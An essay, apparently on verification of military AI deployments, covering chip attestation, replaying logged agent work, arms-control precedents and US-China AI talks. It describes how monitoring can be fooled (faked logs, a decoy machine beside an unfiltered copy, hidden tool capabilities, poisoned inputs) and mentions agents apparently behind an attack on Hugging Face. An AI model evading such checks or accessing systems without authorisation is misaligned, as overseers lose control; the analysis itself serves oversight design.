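Most current practice checks a system only once, usually at start-up, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the American non-profit MITRE and two companies. The draft proposes three layers of evidence.

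| Layer | What it is meant to establish | Evidence about the analyst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The chips are genuine, their basic software is up to date, and nobody has opened them for debugging | Signed reports from the processor and every GPU |
| Image | The loaded software is what the operator intended | Hashes of the software, system prompt and safeguard settings; a signature on the weights; a signed list of permitted data sources |
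| Runtime | The software still behaves as expected | New programs, network connections and the state of the operating system, checked every minute by default |

Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start would take too long. The framework instead checks them during decryption, using a method that fails if anyone has altered the file.

New tools need a separate check. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its login credentials normally remain valid, although it can now do much more. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list into the credentials and refusing access whenever the current list's hash differs. If a tool's code is secret, however, the hash covers only the public description, so the tool's owner could give a search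 function the power to delete records while leaving its name, version and description, and therefore the hash, unchanged.

The runtime layer can flag a connection to a data source that is not on the signed list, but it does not check whether the data is accurate. If a permitted ship-tracking feed includes a fake tanker, every check will pass. Spina and colleagues say this kind of evidence does not cover hostile instructions in documents or training data that someone poisoned before it arrived. They also acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of activity will not trigger an alarm. For example, an agent whose normal work is writing to a shared database could fill it with false assessments undetected.

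Hardware does not measure human procedures either. The register value is the same whether an officer reads each message before approving it or, as in AISI's test of Astra, a script answers the requests.

### Whose key signs the report

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the company that made the chip. If the American agent runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, a Chinese official would have to believe that no American agency could persuade either company to certify a signing key that exists outside a genuine chip. An American official would have the same worry about a Chinese agent running on Huawei chips.

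Spina and colleagues distinguish between reports that rely only on the chipmaker's certificates and those that also pass through a checking service run by a cloud provider or the chipmaker. They want every report to disclose which kind it is, so that the recipient can decide what to accept. The Chinese official might have to choose between trusting one American company and trusting two.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that each party can rely on the report it trusts. But every additional chip must hold the secret files, and one flawed chip is enough to leak them. An American service that ran its agent on a Chinese processor to satisfy Beijing would put its weights and intercepts inside a Chinese product.

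The chips also have ordinary flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A person with physical access to a machine has more ways to defeat its protections than a remote attacker, and a state always has that access to its own computers.

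The report also has to leave a classified network, which is designed to keep information in. A random number must go in and a signed answer must come out, and this must happen regularly to keep the evidence current. Spina and colleagues would count a system as failed after about two missed reports in a row, or two minutes of silence by default. But a classified network may go silent for legitimate reasons, such as a jammed link. A courier could carry the numbers and answers instead, but the evidence would be hours or days old when it arrived.

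The MITRE framework limits disclosure by checking measurements against reference values inside the protected environment and sending out only a signed verdict. This suits an organisation that trusts the checking software and chose the reference values, but a rival would need to inspect both the software and the values. The framework also proposes a public log of verdicts to expose anyone who suppresses a failure. For a secretly deployed AI agent, this log would reveal when the agent was working.

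### Re-running logged work

A verifying state could avoid relying on the signing keys of the operator's chips by repeating some of the agent's work. The declaring state would log the input and output of every step. The verifying state would pick steps at random, run the declared weights on the logged inputs, and check whether the results match the logged outputs. Baker and colleagues propose such partial re-execution for training and use.

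Zhou gives a formula, equivalent to the rule of three, for how often an operator could have run a different model when every replay matches. If 300 randomly chosen steps all match, we can be 95% confident that the declared model ran on more than 99% of steps. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps a night, a different model could still have run on up to about ten of them. The calculation also assumes that a replay always catches a substitution.

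That assumption is doubtful because outputs often differ for innocent reasons. Language models usually choose words partly at random. Sokolov points out that an exact repeat would need the original run's settings and initial random-number generator state, as well as the same software and hardware. Chips that add many numbers in parallel can add them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8. The verifying state therefore has to accept small differences, and an operator could hide a small change among them.

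Replay becomes harder when agents pass work to each other. Zhou proves that a single unverifiable agent breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it. In the earlier example of three connected agents, if nobody could reproduce the drone agent's work, replaying the targeting agent would confirm only that it responded as declared to material of unknown origin.

The replays also need somewhere to run, since the declaring state will not hand over its weights and intercepts. Baker and colleagues describe a small computer cluster that both states secure. The verifying state supplies and guards the computers, while the declaring state controls the building and everything that leaves it, so that ideally only a pass or fail result gets out. The declaring state would still have to put its intelligence secrets on a rival's hardware.

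A dishonest operator could also run the declared model on invented documents and submit those logs. Every replay would match, because the model did produce the outputs. Baker and colleagues want further tests for faked logs, but these would have to distinguish invented documents from real ones.

### The copy that nobody declared

Remote attestation was designed for a machine's users. The Pentagon, for example, could use it to confirm that a contractor's platform still runs the model version that the Pentagon tested. Spina and colleagues tie each attestation report to the encrypted connection between the user and the machine, so that an impostor cannot show the user a genuine report and then receive the user's data on another machine.

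A rival state has no such connection, because it doesn't send work to the American agent. Attestation can show it that one system ran, but not that no other did. The declaring state could keep one machine in a locked room with the certified weights, the declared prompt and a working message filter. That machine could answer every challenge correctly for years, and every signed report would be true, while the analysts used another machine down the corridor with the same weights and no filter.

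The framework by Baker and colleagues separates declared from undeclared computing and sets two checks for each. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that it happened as described and that it followed the rules. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. A cheat will choose whichever of these four checks is weakest, so even excellent evidence about the declared machine cannot make up for gaps in the other checks.

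They propose six layers of verification for large projects. Any one layer could in principle cover all four checks if fully developed. The last column of the table applies their brief remarks on smaller deployments to the analyst agent.

| Layer | How it works | Could it find a second copy of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of all their work, or refuse to do forbidden work | Possibly, if every capable chip has the features |
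| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read a sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Possibly, on machines the verifier knows about |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, and the verifier compares them with the declared work | Unlikely, because a small job fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
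| Interviews with staff | The verifier questions employees within agreed limits | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Unreliable, though it needs no cooperation |

An agent for one team of analysts might run on a single server with eight chips. If a state had 100,000 chips and inspectors examined 1,000 of them at random, they would have about an 8% chance of picking at least one of those eight. They could then detect the agent only if it had left some trace on the chip. Power meters accurate to 1% could miss the equivalent of 1,000 chips. The layers that depend on staff work best for large projects, such as GPT-4, whose technical report lists 287 contributors. But an intelligence service could run a second copy of an existing model with a few carefully vetted people.

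The two layers that might reach such a deployment are also among the least developed. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, unless substantial further research is done, states could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors. Encrypting the weights so that only chips with the right security features can read them would let a verifier keep track of every copy. But this cannot contain a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss, or one whose unencrypted weights the service already has.

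Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run would make hidden machines useless. But if a rival state issued the licences, it could switch off the other side's military systems. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a small, known set of the declaring state's own chips grants the licences and the verifying state monitors how many are granted. The verifying state could detect an unexplained licence but not block it. The scheme would not cover chips that run without licences, such as older ones.

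A declaring state could make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on finding every machine. In the MITRE framework, a system can lose access to encryption keys when its report fails. By the same method, a state could make its target database accept entries only from a machine with a valid report. A second copy could still produce target lists, but it could not submit them to the database. Inspectors would have to examine the database's entry point and confirm that no other connection bypasses it. They would also have to consider that an analyst could read the second copy's list and type it into the approved system.

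## Can states disclose deployment conditions without giving away secrets?

Inspections and hardware checks compare a running system with a declaration, so a state must first decide what to declare. A full declaration of the analyst agent would let a rival check every part of the system, but it would also help the rival build a copy to practise attacks on. If the service declared only that it uses AI to analyse intelligence, it would reveal very little, but the rival would have almost nothing to check.

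### The trade-off in arms control

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for monitoring prevents many arms control deals. Rivals should often prefer a deal, because arming is expensive and, when both arm, often leaves neither safer relative to the other. But each state must see enough of the other's forces to notice cheating, and what it sees may also help it defeat those forces. If detecting cheating takes more transparency than a state can safely allow, there will be no deal, even if both sides want one.

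One of their cases is Iraq, which obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Iraqi government had reason to fear that thorough inspections would help the United States attack it. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

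Military AI looks like a hard case for the same reason. Knowing how many missiles a state has doesn't let a rival stop one in flight, but knowing an agent's instructions brings it much closer to knowing how to deceive the agent. A second difficulty is that a server running an intelligence agent looks like one running a payroll assistant. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and they see many unrelated secrets in the process.

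### What armies disclose under the Vienna Document

Rival armies have still exchanged a good deal of information. The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, is a set of politically binding rules among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States and Russia. The rules call for each state to report, by 15 December each year, how its forces in Europe and Central Asia will be organised on 1 January, including each unit's location and its numbers of troops and major weapons.

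States must also announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead. This applies to exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, a state must also invite observers. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where others doubt its compliance, as well as visits to check the yearly data. A state worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

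The rules protect secrets by limiting detail. States report how many tanks a brigade has, but not its war plans or how well its crews shoot. Inspectors have no right to enter sensitive points that are normally closed to visitors.

States can also avoid the duties by declaring troop numbers below the thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, 300 below the level that requires observers, and NATO officials thought the real number was considerably higher. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved need no advance notice, and Russia held many of these. In February 2022, with Russian forces massed on its border, Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure. Russia did not give the explanation Ukraine wanted and stayed away from the meeting that followed. The document remains in effect, but in 2023 Russia, the state whose army most worries its neighbours,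 stopped supplying its yearly data.

### What New START required

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its checks supported each other:

- Twice a year, the two sides exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons.
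- Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a string of letters and numbers that inspectors could read on the weapon.
- Each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status, usually within five days.
- Each side could make 18 inspections a year on at least 32 hours' notice.
- They exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back during a test flight, for up to five launches a year.

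During an inspection, the host put covers over a missile's warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. This let them confirm the number of warheads without seeing their design.

New START worked for about a decade. The US State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. Both sides met the limits by the 2018 deadline. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

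New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The newspaper considers three-way negotiations unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

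Both arrangements broke down as relations between Russia and the West collapsed. A declaration on military AI could fail the same way in a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would most want to know what the other was running.

### Answers without the underlying data

Under New START, inspectors counted warheads on missiles but never confirmed that an object was a genuine warhead. A treaty on dismantling warheads would require that confirmation, but the measurements that identify a warhead also reveal its design. Scientists have proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements, keeps the data inside, and shows only a green or red light.

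British and Norwegian scientists began building an information barrier in 2007, a device that checks an object without revealing the secret measurements. Their prototype measured gamma rays to decide whether an object contained plutonium with the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The host needs to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to be sure it isn't rigged to give a false pass. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

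In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without recording the secret. Neutrons pass through the object to a row of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 700 counts at the first detector and 300 at the second. Before the test, the host secretly preloads the detectors with 300 and 700 counts. If the object is genuine, both detectors end at 1,000, and the inspector learns only that it matches. A fake that adds 600 counts at the first detector would leave it at 900.

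The host might preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on a warhead known to be genuine and which to use on the object being tested. A host who has rigged one set has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection, which falls to about 3% after five rounds.

A sealed device could serve as an information barrier for the analyst agent. It would compare the running configuration with the tested one and report only whether they match, just as the audit prototype by Schnabl and colleagues released only a test result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a more ambitious version, in which an AI system that both states trust examines the other side's model and reports only its conclusion. Neither state has such a system, and each would worry that the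 other had influenced it.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal information, since twenty of them can single out one configuration among more than a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The states would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance. The rival would also learn from a run of "no" answers that the service was changing its agent often, perhaps because it was preparing an operation.

Warheads are easier to compare than AI configurations because physicists can say what makes two warheads alike, whereas two configurations that differ by one word might behave identically or very differently. If a device compared the deployed configuration with the tested one, a green light would mean that nothing had changed since the test, which is useful only if the test was good.

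### A draft declaration for an AI system

The table shows a draft declaration for the analyst agent. The draft uses broad classes, as the Vienna Document does, and identifiers and notices like those in New START.

| Field and sample entry | What it tells the verifying state | What it reveals to an attacker | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model identity:** hash of every weight file | Whether a given test examined these weights | Which model to practise on, if anyone can download it | Signed report from the chip; inspection of the server |
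| **Class of use:** intelligence analysis, no target selection | Which failures matter, and whether they could lead to an attack | That an AI reads captured documents, so planting false ones may work | Interviews with staff; each state's own intelligence |
| **Classes of tools:** search, databases, code, internal mail; no link to weapons | The most serious actions the agent could take directly | Which channels are worth attacking | Inspection of network connections and permissions |
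| **Length of autonomy:** up to 12 hours | Whether the tests ran for long enough | How long an error may go unnoticed | Inspection of the software that enforces the limit; signed logs |
| **Human approval points:** before any message leaves the office | Where a person could stop a mistake | Whom to deceive or overload | Inspection of the blocking program; records of rejected requests |
| **Safeguards:** refusal training and monitoring on, classifiers off | Whether results with or without safeguards apply | Which defences an attacker can ignore | Hashes of the settings; a supervised trial with agreed requests |
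| **Date of last test:** 12 October 2026 | Whether the results are older than the latest changes | How long faults may have gone unrepaired | Signed and dated test record |
| **Notice of major change:** within five days | When to stop relying on old results | When a less familiar version has entered service | Comparison of notices with later hardware reports |

A state could reveal less by declaring how deployment conditions compare with test conditions, instead of the conditions themselves. An attacker could learn from the safeguards entry that the classifiers are off. If the entry instead read "the same safeguards as in the last test", a verifying state that had seen the test report would learn nearly as much. The state could also declare that no run lasts longer than the longest test run. These declarations help only if the test report is safe to share.

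A hash can also give away the entry it is meant to hide. A rival could hash every downloadable model and look for a match. Short entries are even easier to guess. If the state hashed "classifiers off", the rival could hash both "classifiers on" and "classifiers off" and compare. The state can prevent this by adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to the entry before hashing it. The result is called a commitment. The state can open it later by revealing the entry and the salt, but it can't swap in a different entry, because that would change the hash.

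A state could use commitments to hand over sealed entries now and open them in two years, after it has replaced the agent. The information would be less useful to an attacker by then, though the new agent's prompts may resemble the old ones. If several opened entries were consistent with a rival's own intelligence, the rival would have some reason to trust the sealed ones. But a commitment shows only what the state wrote at the time, and the state could have sealed a false entry.

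The most useful details to disclose, relative to the secrecy lost, are probably the classes of tools the model can use and the points where a human must approve its actions. Inspectors can check both without reading any intelligence, and a rival could probably guess anyway that important messages need approval. States should withhold the system prompt, the exact tool descriptions, the data sources and the inputs that caused failures in testing, because each would help an attacker more than a verifier.

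Even broad classes leave room for dispute. A state could truthfully declare "no target selection" for an agent whose report another agent uses to draw up a target list. The two states would have to define each class with examples, and might have to declare which other systems receive the agent's output.

Major changes are also hard to define. New weights, a new class of tools, a longer run or a removed approval step would clearly count. A prompt edit normally wouldn't, but Elbaum and Panter cut a model's escalation score by more than half by adding fewer than 50 words to its prompt. Requiring notice of every edit would overwhelm the verifying state. Six agents whose operators edited their prompts daily would generate 2,190 notices a year, slightly more than the yearly average under New START for both countries' nuclear forces. A workable rule would therefore miss some edits that matter.

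### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Missile silos are large and in known places, so the United States and Russia could watch each other's by satellite. New START forbade interference with this monitoring, and a hidden missile base was always at risk of discovery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar methods for detecting large data centres and large training runs, including satellite images, infrared sensors that pick up waste heat, customs records and the monitoring of power grids. But a state could bury the building, pump the heat into a lake, or buy older chips that attract less attention. An AI agent doing intelligence work on a single server gives off no signature that a satellite could detect.

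AI systems can also be changed much faster than missiles. When New START inspectors named a base, the host had to stop moving missiles there, and nobody could have rebuilt a missile in the 32 hours of notice. An engineer could restore an AI system's declared configuration before the inspectors' aircraft landed and remove it after they left.

Each missile had its own identifier, so inspectors who found the same number on two missiles would have caught a violation. But every copy of a weights file has the same hash, so finding that hash twice would not reveal a violation. An undeclared copy could also do as much damage as the declared one, whereas a few hidden missiles would have mattered less because each side already had hundreds.

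*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents monitoring data centres as more promising than tracking model files. It suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that building closely. It also argues that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. This approach could work for a model that only one state holds and that runs in a few large facilities.

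These differences weaken the comparison, but declarations are still useful. Intelligence agencies already collect fragments of information about each other's AI, which they could check against a declaration. American officials would learn much more from a defector's report that a Chinese agent had no approval step if Beijing had declared one, because a false declaration, unlike silence, is evidence of bad faith. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue for combining imperfect methods so that one covers the gaps in another.

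### What governments have agreed so far

No public agreement requires states to exchange declarations of the conditions in which they deploy AI models. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, is not legally binding. Endorsing states promise to take steps at home but need not tell anyone which systems they have or let anyone inspect them. The November text dropped the February text's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

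A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. Support shrank at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's 20 principles, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. One principle encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where security allows. A rival could learn from this who reviews a state's military AI, but not what the reviewers found.

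The United States and China have done more in direct talks. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would trigger its use or what each side would share, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

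In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices is much easier than exchanging configurations, because a state can describe a testing method without naming the system.

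Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military operations. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)).

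The human-control pledge has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Bessent's version covers a wider range of operations, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve the operation as a whole or each strike. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, approving the whole operation could have required a single approval, while approving each strike could have required more than 13,000. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

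The Shenzhen understanding amounts to a very general version of one field in the draft declaration, the human approval points. It is a policy promise and gives no information about any particular system.

### Why incident reports may come first

Many experts who follow these talks expect little beyond incident reporting for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

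There are good reasons to expect this order. An incident report describes one past event, and the victim often knows about part of it already, whereas a configuration describes what a system can still do. Nuclear arms control also followed a similar order. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972 and did not agree to on-site missile inspections until a 1987 treaty.

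The channel still needs rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants any incident that affects nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

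A state can't report what it doesn't know. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found out only on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents were probably responsible, even though it could read its own logs. A military unit whose agent had strayed into a Chinese network might take as long to find out, and its superiors might then choose not to tell China. If China asked before the unit found out, the honest answer would be "we don't know", which a frightened government could easily take for a lie.

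Hotlines can also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo expects an incident channel to stay useful in tense periods only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

The two approaches could support each other. Suppose the United States had given China sealed entries for the analyst agent, and the agent then sent messages to a Chinese server. American officials could call to say it was a fault and open one entry, dated months earlier, that limited the agent to internal mail. China would learn that the United States had declared this limit before the incident gave it a reason to make excuses, without seeing the prompt, the data sources or the other entries. Officials in Beijing might still suspect that someone had sealed the entry to prepare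 such an excuse, and they would want to compare it with the record of what the agent did on their server.
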